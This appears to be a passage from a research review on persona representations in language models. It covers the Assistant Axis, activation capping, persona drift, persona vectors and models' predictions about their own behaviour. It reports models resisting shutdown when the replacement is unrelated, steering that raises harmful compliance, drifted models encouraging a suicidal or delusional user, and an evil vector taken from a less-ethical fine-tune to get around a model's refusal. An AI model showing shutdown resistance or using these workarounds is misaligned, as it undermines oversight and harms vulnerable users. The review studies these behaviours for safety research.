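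The versions that identified with their weights approved their own shutdown in 74% of decisions if an identical copy would take over, but in 18% if the replacement was unrelated. For the original models, the figures were 47% and 58%. This pattern closely matches the definitions in the training data.

A model can therefore become more resistant to shutdown without any training on claims of consciousness, at least in written scenarios like these. The training data was not entirely neutral, though, because Hao and Ho's definitions specify when the model would "end", and human writing nearly always treats a person's own end as something to avoid.

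Ishikawa and colleagues used reinforcement learning to make five small open-weight models, with up to 8 billion parameters, give more human-like answers to questions such as "Do you fear death?" An untrained copy of each model scored the answers. Any extra training can damage a model's abilities, so the researchers also trained versions with the reward reversed to favour more machine-like answers, and compared five runs in each direction.

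Ishikawa and colleagues found that the human-like versions were less easily swayed by a user's opinion than the machine-like ones, but answered less truthfully on TruthfulQA. Berg and colleagues, by contrast, had found that suppressing the deception features increased both claims of consciousness and truthful answers. The models and methods differ too much for a direct comparison. Still, claims of an inner life and accuracy about ordinary facts do not always rise together, so a better TruthfulQA score is weak evidence that a model's claims about itself are true.

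## The default assistant persona, located and steered in three models

The default assistant is one of many characters that an instruct model can play. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied where this character lies among the others and whether a model stays there during a conversation.

The study used three open-weight models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, because the researchers needed to read and change activations. Three of the five researchers work at Anthropic, but the study did not examine any of the company's Claude models.

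### From 275 roles to a persona space

The team worked with a closed model, Claude Sonnet 4, to draw up 275 roles, ranging from consultant and teacher to ghost and leviathan. Claude also wrote five system prompts for each role. The team then generated 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, such as "How do you view people who take credit for others' work?" Asking every question under each prompt gave 1,200 answers per role. For the default assistant, the team collected answers to the same questions with no system prompt or a neutral one, such as "Respond as yourself".

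Models do not always take on a role. A model told to be a lawyer may write that it is a language model that can offer legal information. The team therefore used GPT-4.1-mini, another closed model, to sort the answers into three groups: fully role-playing, somewhat role-playing (the model still identifies as an AI) and not role-playing. The team discarded the answers that were not role-playing and any group of fewer than ten answers.

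For each remaining group, they averaged the activations at the model's middle layer over all the answer tokens to get a *role vector*. A role could have two vectors, one for full and one for partial role-playing. In total there were 448 vectors for Gemma, 463 for Qwen and 377 for Llama.

*Principal component analysis* finds the directions along which the role vectors differ most. The first component is the direction that captures the most variation. Each later component is the direction, at right angles to all the earlier ones, that captures the most remaining variation.

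| Role | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Consultant | 5 | 2 |
| Reviewer | 5 | 1 |
| Bard | 1 | 2 |
| Ghost | 1 | 1 |

The four roles average (3, 1.5). Each role differs from that average by 2 in the first number and by 0.5 in the second. The analysis squares these differences, giving 4 and 0.25, so the first number accounts for 4/4.25, or about 94%, of the variation. The first component is therefore the direction (1, 0), which separates the consultant and reviewer from the bard and ghost.

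In the real models, covering 70% of the variation between role vectors took four components in Gemma, eight in Qwen and 19 in Llama. Lu and colleagues call the space these components describe *persona space*. When the team measured ordinary assistant answers from a public chat dataset, the components accounted for only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variation in activations. The rest probably reflects the answers' content and sentence structure.

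Internal values from different models are not directly comparable, so the team compared where the roles fall along each component. The table lists three roles from each end.

| Component | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 3 32B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | bohemian, trickster, bard ↔ engineer, analyst, researcher | bohemian, wanderer, trickster ↔ evaluator, examiner, reviewer | ghost, hermit, wraith ↔ interpreter, tutor, evaluator |
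| Second | chef, bartender, playwright ↔ synthesizer, theorist, perfectionist | swarm, hive, egregore ↔ procrastinator, amateur, teenager | avatar, egregore, swarm ↔ teenager, amateur, fool |
| Third | archaeologist, collector, composer ↔ teacher, tutor, instructor | caregiver, counselor, empath ↔ hacker, spy, saboteur | idealist, survivor, blogger ↔ robot, mathematician, virus |

On the first component, role positions correlate above 0.92 between every pair of models. On the second, Qwen and Llama correlate at 0.89, but Gemma correlates with them at less than 0.61. On the third, the correlation between Qwen and Llama falls to 0.56, and Gemma's component is almost unrelated to either. The models therefore share one main contrast between characters, but their persona spaces otherwise differ.

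### The Assistant Axis

The default assistant lies at one end of this shared contrast. On a scale that places a component's two outermost roles at 0 and 1, the default was 0.03 from the nearest end of the first component. On the rest of the top ten components, it was between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearest end, where 0.50 is the midpoint.

Lu and colleagues then defined the *Assistant Axis* as a difference of means, using only the fully role-playing vectors:

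Assistant Axis = mean activation of the default assistant − mean of the role vectors

In the toy case, suppose the default assistant's average is (5, 1.5). Subtracting the role average of (3, 1.5) gives (2, 0), which points the same way as the first component. In the real models, the two directions were similar but not identical. Their *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for directions at right angles, was above 0.71 at the middle layer.

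This subtraction produces a direction with the default at the positive end for any model and any list of roles, so the existence of the axis is not a finding in itself. The evidence comes from the first component, which the team computed without the default assistant and which still sorted the roles by how much they resemble it.

The partial role-playing vectors, which come from answers in which the model still called itself an AI, may have helped produce that result. There were at least 102 of them for Llama and 188 for Qwen, and including so many would tend to create a component that runs from "AI" to "character". Repeating the analysis with only the fully role-playing vectors would show how much the partial ones contributed.

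The pattern also failed in one other model, Llama 3.1 70B, where the first component did not clearly separate assistant-like roles from the rest and the default did not lie at either end. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend using the subtraction instead of the first component.

### Steering along the axis

The team tested whether the axis affects behaviour by steering the models as they answered questions in 50 roles near the assistant end, such as lawyer and debugger. An unsteered model usually plays these roles while still calling itself an AI. The team combined four system prompts per role with five questions, such as "What is your name?", and used DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, to classify who seemed to be speaking.

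Steering away from the assistant made all three models more likely to drop the AI identity. Qwen mostly replaced it with human characters, Gemma tended toward nonhuman ones, and Llama produced both about equally. In the role of a debugger, for example, Qwen called itself Qwen without steering, but with steering it called itself Alex Carter, a software developer with over ten years of experience. Under the strongest steering, the models often produced mystical, theatrical prose. Steering toward the assistant made them more resistant to prompts designed to draw out harmful answers.

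The axis is defined so that steering away from the assistant means steering toward the average of the 275 roles. These include bards, ghosts and oracles, which may explain some of the mystical prose. The choice of roles can't fully explain the results, though, because Qwen invented ordinary careers when steered with the same set. Lu and colleagues also don't report steering with unrelated directions at the same strength, so some of the strangest output may simply come from disrupting the model.

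### Base models and instruct models

Developers create the assistant character after pretraining, but the direction that separates it from other characters may exist before then. To test this, Lu and colleagues gave the base version of Gemma 2 27B the answers that the instruct version had written and repeated the analysis on the base model's activations. The first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those of the instruct model. The researchers conclude that the main differences between personas are probably already present after pretraining.

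However, the base model only read this text. Any model that predicts text well has to distinguish a bard's speech from a consultant's, so the result does not show that base Gemma would take on these characters itself, or that it has a default character. The paper also seems to contain a labelling error, because it prints the same lists of Gemma roles for the instruct model in one table and the base model in another.

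Similar caution applies when researchers use the axis to measure text. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), which reuses the 275 roles, notes that a claim about staying near the Assistant Axis must specify which model processed the text.

The steering test on base models is more informative because the base models wrote their own text. The team took the axis from the instruct versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, added it to the activations of the base versions, and had them complete openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as". A closed model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, sorted the completions. With steering toward the assistant, the completions described more therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals, and fewer people with a religious or spiritual purpose. The speakers also described themselves as friendlier and kinder. Lu and colleagues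 suggest that the assistant grew out of helpful human characters in the pretraining data and later acquired other associations, such as being an AI.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) supports part of this account. The study used 17 checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, a fully open model, to find out when vectors for single traits, such as evil and sycophancy, first appear. The researchers described a character in the third person ("Alex operates with intent to cause harm") and had the model continue the text, so the vectors came from the base model's own writing.

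Usable vectors appeared after only 0.22% of pretraining and could still steer the finished instruct model, although the directions later changed a lot. The early vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining. In the base model, the evil trait was close to full strength after about 12 billion tokens, while humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining.

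Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that later training mostly strengthens or weakens existing personas. However, their experiment covered four traits and did not include the default assistant. The result makes it more plausible that the assistant's helpful and polite side originates in pretraining, but it provides little evidence about where the assistant's identity as an AI comes from.

### Persona drift

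*Persona drift* is a gradual move away from a model's usual character during a conversation. Lu and colleagues looked for it in conversations about coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI. The study needed thousands of long conversations, so two closed models (GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) and one open-weight model (Kimi K2) played the user. For each topic and each pairing of models, the team ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns and projected the average activation of each reply onto the Assistant Axis.

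All three subject models stayed close to the default assistant persona when they helped with code. They mostly did so in writing tasks too, although Gemma drifted somewhat, probably because users asked for particular literary voices. In the therapy-like and philosophical conversations, every model moved well away from the default persona, whichever model played the user.

The team also looked at which messages came before high and low positions. Requests for checklists, technical explanations, edits and practical instructions kept the models near the default. Four kinds of message led to low positions:

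- pressure to reflect on the model's own workings
- demands to describe what its experience is like
- requests for a specific authorial voice
- emotional disclosures from a vulnerable user

The content of the latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position, but for only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Much of the movement seems to be a response to what the user has just written, so "drift" may be a slightly misleading word, since it suggests that the model gradually moves away from its default persona. In one conversation, Qwen began by playing a corrupt information broker, and ordinary requests for explanations brought it back into the default range.

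A separate test provides the evidence that low positions lead to harm. The researchers assigned the 275 roles in opening turns, then followed each opening with 440 harmful questions. The position of the first reply correlated with the rate of harmful answers at 0.39 to 0.52, accounting for 15% to 27% of the variation. Answers near the assistant end were rarely harmful. Further away, the rate of harmful answers depended heavily on the character. The angel and the demon were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

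Since the researchers assigned these roles, the test does not show that drift in an ordinary conversation has the same effect. The paper's evidence for that is a few case studies with simulated users. In one, Qwen encouraged a user's growing belief that they had awakened a new kind of mind, even after the user mentioned that their family was worried. In another, Llama encouraged a user who hinted at suicide. The case studies show that such failures happen but do not measure how often.

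The assistant persona may also be less stable during coding than these results suggest. *ContextEcho* (2026) found drift in much longer sessions with models working as coding agents. The 23 models, from ten organisations, varied widely in how much they drifted. Because some of them were closed, the study measured drift from the text rather than from activations, so its definition of drift differs from the one used above. Inserting an exchange of about 78 tokens largely restored the assistant's usual manner. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) connects persona drift with the stable end states that models can reach when they talk to each other.

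### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues tried to prevent drift with *activation capping*. Ordinary steering adds the same amount to every activation. Capping sets a minimum position on the Assistant Axis and changes only the activations that fall below it:

new activation = old activation + (minimum − projection) × axis, if the projection is below the minimum

The axis here has a length of 1. In the toy case it is (1, 0), so an activation's projection is its first number. With a minimum projection of 4, the activation (2.5, 1) becomes (4, 1), and (4.5, 2) stays the same because its projection is already above 4.

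The team tested capping on Qwen and Llama, but not on Gemma. Capping worked best when applied across layers 46 to 53 of Qwen's 64 and layers 56 to 71 of Llama's 80. The best minimum was the 25th percentile of the projections in a sample of 912,000 answers.

With these settings, the rate of harmful answers fell by nearly 60% in relative terms on 1,100 prompts that assign a harmful character. Without capping, the three models in the study gave harmful answers to between 65.3% and 88.5% of such prompts, so a 60% cut from a rate of 80% would still leave 32%. Capping also made both models respond more sensibly when the team replayed the case studies, although the team reused the simulated users' original messages rather than adapting them to the new replies.

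The reduction came without an overall loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and some settings slightly improved a few scores. But the team tried many combinations of layers and minimums, and chose the best one using the same harmful prompts and ability tests on which it reports results. The results would probably be somewhat worse on new prompts.

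It is also unclear whether the cap affects only unusual answers. Lu and colleagues report that the 25th percentile is about where the default assistant's average lies, so a minimum set there would also raise the values of many ordinary answers. The figure is also surprisingly low for a character supposed to lie at the extreme end. One possible reason is that the sample included many answers with an assigned trait, such as calm or methodical, and some of these may look even more assistant-like than the default.

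The four ability tests don't include playing a character, the ability that capping seems most likely to damage. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tested a similar ability using a different method, restricting a set of persona directions during fine-tuning. The model's score for portraying a bad author on request fell from 9.31 to 3.50, but was 9.56 with an equally strong restriction on random directions. A capped model might likewise be worse at writing a convincing villain for a novelist.

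### Other lists of characters

Principal component analysis finds the largest contrast in whatever list the researchers supply. The list in *The Assistant Axis* contains both professionals and supernatural beings, so it is not very surprising that the first component separates them. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the list is probably incomplete.

Other lists of personas or traits give different components. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) used harmful and harmless personas, and its first component separated the two groups, with the default assistant close to the harmless one. *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026) studied Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Its first component ran from a persona that refuses requests to a frustrated one, and its third separated a persona that writes in emoji from one that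 writes in capitals. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) used 385 single traits and found two main components that resemble the social and intellectual dimensions along which people judge one another.

The direction from the average role to the default assistant is real and useful, but it is the main dimension of persona only for a particular list of roles. The high correlations between Gemma, Qwen and Llama do not remove this limit, because all three played the same 275 roles. A stronger test would use several lists from independent sources, such as occupations from a census and characters from novels, and check whether the default assistant is still at one end of the first component.

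### Other languages

Because the models and role vectors are public, other researchers can build on the work. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), for example, used the published vectors to steer sycophancy. The most thorough follow-up, *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026), rebuilt the English axis in Qwen 3 32B from 30 of the original roles and 50 of the original questions. The rebuilt axis had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published one, close to the 0.969 between two of the paper's own English runs. The axis can therefore be reproduced from a much smaller sample, but because the roles came from the same list, it remains open whether a different list would produce the same axis.

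They then translated the roles and questions and built a separate axis for each of 30 other languages. The table groups these languages by their share of pages in Common Crawl, a large public collection of web text.

| Share of web pages | Examples | Average cosine similarity with the English axis | Answers judged fully role-playing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1% | Spanish, German | 0.846 | 82.4% |
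| 0.1% to 1% | Korean, Hindi | 0.777 | 68.4% |
| Under 0.1% | Tamil, Swahili | 0.577 | 37.9% |

Spanish was the most similar to English, at 0.911, and Swahili the least, at 0.378. Two separate Swahili runs agreed at 0.886, so random variation explains little of the gap. Translation quality might explain more of it, since GPT-5.6 Sol translated everything and no human checked the translations. The link between a language's share of web pages and its similarity to English also appeared in Gemma 2 27B and, more weakly, in Llama 3.3 70B.

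In Qwen, the default assistant's average position was below the English minimum for capping in all 30 languages, so a cap set in English would alter the model's normal behaviour in all of them. Yoo and colleagues suggest that in languages with little web text, the default assistant is already closer to role-playing, which would make it easier to push out of character.

Another explanation is that the English axis partly measures language. The default answers involved no role-playing, yet their positions on the axis fell when only the language changed. A change of subject or style might also lower them. Conversations about grief and consciousness differ in wording and tone from conversations about code, so some of the apparent persona drift may come from the topic. Researchers could test this by asking the default assistant single, neutral questions about grief or consciousness, then counting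 as drift only how much further the model moves in a long conversation on the same subject.

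## Whether an induced trait changes choices as well as words

A persona can show up in how a model describes itself, in the reasons it writes for a decision, and in the decision itself. Researchers often measure only the self-description, because a questionnaire is easy to run, and assume that decisions will match it. Several recent experiments test this assumption for single traits such as altruism or risk-taking, whereas the Assistant Axis separates whole characters.

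Many of these studies use *persona vectors*, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in *Persona Vectors* (2025). A persona vector is a difference of means for a trait that the researcher describes in ordinary language. Chen and colleagues applied the method to sycophancy, hallucination (making up facts) and evil.

### Altruism in games with money

Sun and Zhang used the method to steer Qwen 2.5-7B toward altruism in six games. The simplest is the Dictator Game, in which Agent 1 receives $100 and decides how much to give to Agent 2, who has no say. If Agent 1 gives x dollars, the payoffs are:

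Agent 1: 100 − x

Agent 2: x

Agent 1 loses every dollar it gives, and there is no later round in which generosity could pay off, so a player who cares only about money gives nothing. Without steering, Qwen gave $15 on average and kept $85. With a steering coefficient of 3, it gave as much as $55, which is more than half.

The stated reasons also changed. The word "kind" appeared about 1.1 times per answer at a coefficient of 3, compared with 0.02 without steering. At −3, Qwen wrote about payoffs instead, and "utility" appeared 1.5 times per answer, compared with 0.2 without steering.

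Steering away from altruism had a much weaker effect on choices. It made Qwen slightly more selfish down to a coefficient of −2, but beyond that, offers in the Dictator Game and one other game rose again. Sun and Zhang suggest that altruism and selfishness may not be opposite ends of one direction. Alternatively, strong steering of any kind may disrupt the model and move its offers away from their usual low level. Sun and Zhang do not report steering with random directions, which would help separate these explanations.

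The mismatch between words and choices was clearer for a second trait, forgiveness. In the Trust Game, Agent 1 has $100 and can send part of it to Agent 2, who receives triple the amount and decides how much to return. If Agent 1 sends $30, Agent 2 receives $90. Agent 1 then finishes with $70 + $45 = $115 if Agent 2 returns half, and $70 if Agent 2 returns nothing.

Sun and Zhang told the model that Agent 2 had returned nothing last time. As they increased the steering toward forgiveness, the LLM judge rated the model's answers as more forgiving, but the model sent less money. It wrote about rebuilding confidence carefully and proposed small amounts, around $30. Without steering, it wrote more about the possible profit.

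A player may send a lot in the hope of a large return, so the amount sent doesn't measure forgiveness alone. The Dictator Game choice is easier to interpret because giving money there can't earn the player anything.

Sun and Zhang also built a vector for expecting altruism from others. It had a larger effect than the ordinary altruism vector on the model's predictions of what Agent 2 would give. They conclude that the model represents its own altruism at least partly separately from other agents' altruism. But they built the expectation vector from prompts about predicting behaviour, so it may simply work best on prediction questions.

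### Risk-taking in questionnaires and tasks

How researchers build a direction matters a great deal. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) compared nine ways of building a direction for risk-taking in four open-weight models (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Ministral-3-8B). They measured how each direction changed both self-reports and choices.

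One of the two tasks was the Columbia Card Task, in which the model faces 32 face-down cards and knows how many are loss cards. Each gain card adds points, while a loss card carries a large penalty and ends the round. The model states in advance how many cards it would turn over. In the other task, it states how many times it would pump up a balloon that earns money with each pump but may burst.

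The researchers collected self-reports with two questionnaires designed for people. In DOSPERT, respondents rate how likely they are to do 30 risky things. The BFI-44 covers broad personality traits and has no questions about risk, so the researchers combined its scores into a profile that earlier work had linked to risk-taking in people.

They read every result from the answer probabilities, so they needed no LLM judge. For the card task, the score is:

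score = log P(more than 16 cards) − log P(16 cards or fewer)

Suppose steering toward risk gives "more than 16 cards" a probability of 0.4, and steering away from risk gives it a probability of 0.2. The scores are log(0.4/0.6) = −0.41 and log(0.2/0.8) = −1.39. Their difference, called the swing, is 0.98.

Disturbing the model can also cause a swing, so Kocielnik and colleagues steered each model with eight random directions as well. They divided every swing by the standard deviation of the swings from the random directions. If that standard deviation is 0.2, the swing in the example is 4.9 standard deviations. An effect counted only if it was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the random average, in the expected direction. The table gives the median effect for each kind of direction.

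| Source of the direction | Effect on choices | Effect on self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for the task, such as "Flip as many cards as possible" | 6.2 | 33.4 on DOSPERT, 6.9 on the BFI-44 |
| The model's own choices in the task | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of a risk-taking person | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Broad personality profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Steering with directions built from descriptions of people changed the models' questionnaire answers but not their choices in the tasks. Across the two kinds of description, 31 of 40 questionnaire tests passed the threshold, compared with none of the 40 task tests. Stronger steering did not change this pattern.

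The directions built from the model's own choices showed the opposite pattern. The researchers built one by comparing activations on card boards where the model would turn many cards with activations on boards where it would turn few. This direction had a very large effect on choices in the same task, but only 7% of that effect carried over to the other task, so it is hard to call it a general willingness to take risks. It may partly represent how safe the board looks, since the model presumably turns more cards when a board has few loss cards.

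Only the steering vectors built from task instructions changed both choices and self-reports. To find out why, the researchers built 12 directions for features such as large quantities and agreement with questionnaire items, and subtracted them from the steering vectors. The task-instruction vectors then kept only 32% of their effect on choices (95% confidence interval 18 to 47), too little to pass the threshold at any strength, while the vectors built from the model's own choices kept 74%. Most of the loss came from removing quantity cues. But players take risks in this task by turning more cards, so the subtraction may also have removed part of what the researchers wanted to measure.

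In the last experiment, the researchers mixed a direction that changed choices with one that changed self-reports. They called the result coherent if both scores moved the same way and anti-coherent if they moved opposite ways. Two unrelated scores would move the same way about half the time, and this measure does not account for the size of each change.

When both parts of the mixture pointed toward the same attitude to risk, the result was coherent in 91% of cases. When the researchers reversed the self-report part, the result was anti-coherent in 77% of cases (69% to 89% depending on the model), so a steered model could report more caution while choosing more cards. Anti-coherence was less common when the choice direction by itself also changed self-reports slightly, which suggests that choices and self-reports are weakly connected.

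The two measures therefore moved together when the researchers named the task in the instructions or steered both measures at once. Neither result shows that a single disposition controls both.

Sun and Zhang's altruism vector, by contrast, did change choices. One of the nine risk directions used Chen and colleagues' method and still did not change them, so the method is unlikely to explain the difference. The instructions used to create the altruism vector may explain more, because instructions to emphasise selfless choices and recommend generous behaviour are closer to task instructions than to a description of a kind person.

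The answer format also differed. Sun and Zhang asked for a decision and a short justification, so the model may have written altruistic reasons before it named an amount, whereas Kocielnik and colleagues read the choice directly. Measuring the probability of each dollar amount in the Dictator Game before the model writes anything would show whether the altruism vector changes the choice when the model hasn't written reasons first.

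### Personas set by a prompt

Most persona experiments describe a character in the prompt instead of steering the model. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the effects of these descriptions follow rules that hold for new questions, models and wordings. They varied 57 attributes, from age and gender to values and daily habits, one at a time. The questions covered opinions, decisions and social judgments, and each had two possible answers, A and B.

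The effect of an attribute is the change it causes in the log odds of the model choosing option A over option B. Suppose answering as someone comfortable with risk instead of someone cautious raises the log odds of A by 0.5 in the base model and by 1.0 after further training. Training has doubled the effect, so the effect's *gain* is 2. If the difference between answering as a man and as a woman shrinks from 0.4 to 0.2, the gain for that attribute is 0.5, so no single multiplier can describe both changes.

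Zhou and colleagues studied seven pairs of open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each pair consisting of a base model and a trained version. They estimated the gains on 181 questions and used them to predict the effects on 45 new ones. Separate gains for each attribute and type of question predicted the new answers significantly better than one shared gain in two of the seven pairs, OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5. The improvement was modest. In OLMo-3, the typical prediction error fell from 1.054 to 1.010 in log odds. Training strengthened most effects in OLMo-3 but weakened those of gender for all three types of question.

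Zhou and colleagues also compared successive training stages in OLMo-2, OLMo-3 and Tülu-3. The first stage after the base model is supervised fine-tuning on example responses, and the second is direct preference optimisation on pairs of better and worse responses. For each stage, they checked how well a single multiplier described the changes. In supervised fine-tuning, the multiplier's error was 63% to 97% of the error from predicting no change, compared with only 22% to 31% in preference optimisation.

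Supervised fine-tuning therefore changed how much the attributes mattered relative to one another, while preference optimisation mostly strengthened or weakened them together. A single multiplier usually fits small changes better, which could explain some of this contrast, but not in OLMo-3, where both stages changed the effects by similar amounts.

This comparison requires a checkpoint saved between the two stages, which the developers of OLMo and Tülu publish. For the Llama and Qwen models in the study, the researchers had only the base and final versions, so they could measure the total change but not how much each stage contributed. Closed providers normally offer only the finished model.

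Zhou and colleagues found that gains learned from one model were of little use for another. They took the gains from one pair and adjusted their overall strength to fit a different pair. In 40 of 42 such transfers, the adjusted gains predicted the new effects worse than one shared gain did, significantly so in 29. When the prompts were reworded, gains learned from the new wording worked better than gains carried over from the old one in all six pairs tested. Changing only the examples in the prompt did less harm, and the old gains often remained useful.

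Persona effects also depend on what else the prompt contains. In base models, a trait placed in a full character profile had only 2% to 10% of the effect it had by itself. Effects this small are sensitive to numerical precision, but the drop is large enough to matter to anyone who tests a trait with a one-line persona and then uses it in a detailed biography.

A model can also respond strongly to a persona without answering as such people would. On questions from US surveys, the models got the direction of differences between groups right only 57% to 70% of the time, while two halves of the human sample agreed with each other 95% of the time.

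### Traits that a model already shows

A steering experiment can be misleading if the model already shows the trait. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, therefore measured 53 traits before and after steering in two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. An LLM judge scored each answer from 0 to 100. The team called a trait *natural* if it scored at least 70 without steering and rose by no more than 10 points with it. A trait was *steerable* if it started below 70 and rose by at least 10 points. It was *intractable* if it started low and barely moved, or if the team could not get usable examples of it.

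| Domain | Number of traits | Qwen3-8B: natural / steerable / intractable | gpt-oss-20b: natural / steerable / intractable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to patients | 17 | 6 / 10 / 1 | 6 / 10 / 1 |
| General style and character | 19 | 3 / 16 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 4 |
| Teaching young children | 8 | 6 / 2 / 0 | 7 / 1 / 0 |
| Working as an agent | 9 | 9 / 0 / 0 | 9 / 0 / 0 |

The table leaves out evil for gpt-oss-20b because the model refused to produce the examples of evil answers that the method needs. Zeng and colleagues instead took the vector from a public copy that had been fine-tuned to be less ethical, and added it to the original model. The average evil score of the answers rose to about 62, with a spread of 44 points, which suggests that most answers were either very evil or not evil at all. This transfer was possible because anyone can fine-tune public weights and publish the result.

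Steering mostly strengthened traits that developers would normally train a model to avoid, such as exaggeration and sycophancy. Natural traits had less room to rise, since a trait that starts at 90 can gain at most 10 points. Steering the model away from them would be a better test, but Zeng and colleagues did not do this systematically. They also used no random directions as controls, and gpt-oss-20b scored its own answers.

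The team also steered Qwen3-8B toward two traits at once, using all 171 pairs from the general group. In 40 pairs, both traits scored more than 20 points lower than when steered separately, even though both traits in all 40 pairs were steerable. A researcher who wants a character that is, for example, both sarcastic and optimistic has to test the combination, because good results for each trait separately do not guarantee good results for the two together.

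All nine agent traits, including "ethical" and "resourceful", were natural in both models. But the models only had to describe a plan. In one question, another agent had stopped work because the instructions were unclear, and the model had to answer "How would you proceed?" A high score shows that the model describes an ethical or resourceful plan. To find out whether it would carry out the plan, researchers would have to give it the task.

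### What models predict about their own behaviour

Such descriptions may contain little information about the model that produced them. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), Blandfort and Pawar compared models' predictions of their own behaviour with their measured behaviour. They ran nine sets of tests on open and closed models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, covering behaviours such as sycophancy, lying under pressure and misuse of tools.

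In the sycophancy test, a model answers questions on many school and university subjects, and a user then disputes its correct answers. The researchers count how often the model gives in on each subject and ask it to predict these rates. A good prediction would be higher for the subjects in which the model gives in more often, but Llama 3.3 70B predicted 0% for every subject.

Blandfort and Pawar also asked each model the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". The table shows the average correlation between the predictions and the model's behaviour, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relationship.

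| Information in the question | Prediction about itself | Prediction about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 |

Predictions improved when the models had more information, but not when a model was asked about itself. When the models had the exact questions, the average of other models' predictions about themselves correlated at 0.35 with the target model's behaviour, higher than the target's own predictions did. The other models' measured behaviour correlated with it at 0.53. The predictions seem to reflect general knowledge of how AI assistants behave, which models can get from their training data.

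The one consistent effect of asking models about themselves appeared on tests where a high rate is harmful. Models given only a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. A model's statement that it would not lie under pressure is therefore weak evidence of what it would do.

These results do not rule out every kind of self-knowledge. On the capability tests, the models shared nearly all of the reliable variation between subjects, so almost nothing specific to one model was left to predict. The agent tests left much more room for self-knowledge, but the model saw only the opening of a long task. The correlations also compare situations within one model, whereas psychologists validating a questionnaire usually compare people, checking whether those who report more of a trait also show more of it. A model could be poor at predicting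 where it will give in and still be right that it gives in more often than other models.

### Prompting, steering and fine-tuning

*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) compared ways of inducing 50 behaviours, most of them in Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4.1 scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how strongly it showed the behaviour.

| Behaviour | Prompting | Steering |
|---|---|---|
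| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 87.9 | 90.8 |
| Harmful tendencies, such as manipulation | 69.4 | 71.3 |
| Familiar characters, such as a pirate | 88.7 | 67.1 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 89.1 | 51.4 |

Steering worked about as well as prompting for general tendencies but much worse for particular characters. Bas and Novak's explanation is that a steering direction can shift the manner of an answer but does not supply the facts that make it sound like Marie Curie. A prompt that names her makes it easy for the model to use what it has learned about her.

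Steering also damaged the answers. Coherence averaged 49.3, compared with about 88 for prompting, and relevance to the question averaged 44.0, compared with about 80. These averages cover all trials, with coefficients from 1 to 20. Quality fell sharply as the coefficient rose, so a well-chosen coefficient would probably do less damage than the average. The researchers also steered at only one layer. A direction based on more examples could tolerate stronger steering, but a larger difference between the examples with and without the behaviour did not predict better results.

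The scores measure text, so they can't show which method is better at changing choices. Kocielnik and colleagues also tried the same descriptions and instructions as prompts and found a pattern similar to that from steering. Describing a risk-taker in the prompt is therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

Bas and Novak list fine-tuning as a third method but report no scores for it. Other studies suggest that fine-tuning can link choices and self-description more closely. Kocielnik and colleagues cite earlier work in which models fine-tuned on risky choices began to describe themselves as risk-seeking. Blandfort and Pawar tried to teach four models about themselves by fine-tuning them on records of their own behaviour. The models became better at narrow predictions of the kind they had practised, but the training also changed their behaviour, so their answers partly described how they had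 behaved before it.

Fine-tuning can also spread an ethical outlook from a few examples. In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Mistral 7B on responses to harmful requests that another open-weight model had revised to follow one of four sets of principles. Three came from ethical theories: consequentialism, which judges actions by their results; deontology, which judges them by moral rules; and virtue ethics, which emphasises good character. The fourth made the model subordinate to humans. Some versions were trained only on requests about harassment or only on those about illegal acts, but even the weakest of these gave harmful answers about 56 percentage points less often on a general safety test. The researchers then asked each model whether it would say each of 360 statements about ethics, and Claude,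 a closed model, classified the answers. The consequentialist and deontological versions shifted toward their own theories. The original model already agreed with virtue ethics, and the subordinate versions gave less clear results, partly because one of them hedged so much. Training on responses to requests can therefore change what a model says about its principles, but the questionnaire does not show whether the consequentialist version would, for example, break a promise to produce a better result.

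### When a questionnaire score may be called a trait

A trait is a disposition that shows up in different situations, so a questionnaire score measures a trait only if it helps to predict what the model does outside the questionnaire. This standard should not be too strict, because people also fall short of it. Kocielnik and colleagues cite a large study in which people's answers to different risk questionnaires agreed with one another but correlated only weakly with behaviour in risk tasks. The tasks also correlated weakly with one another.

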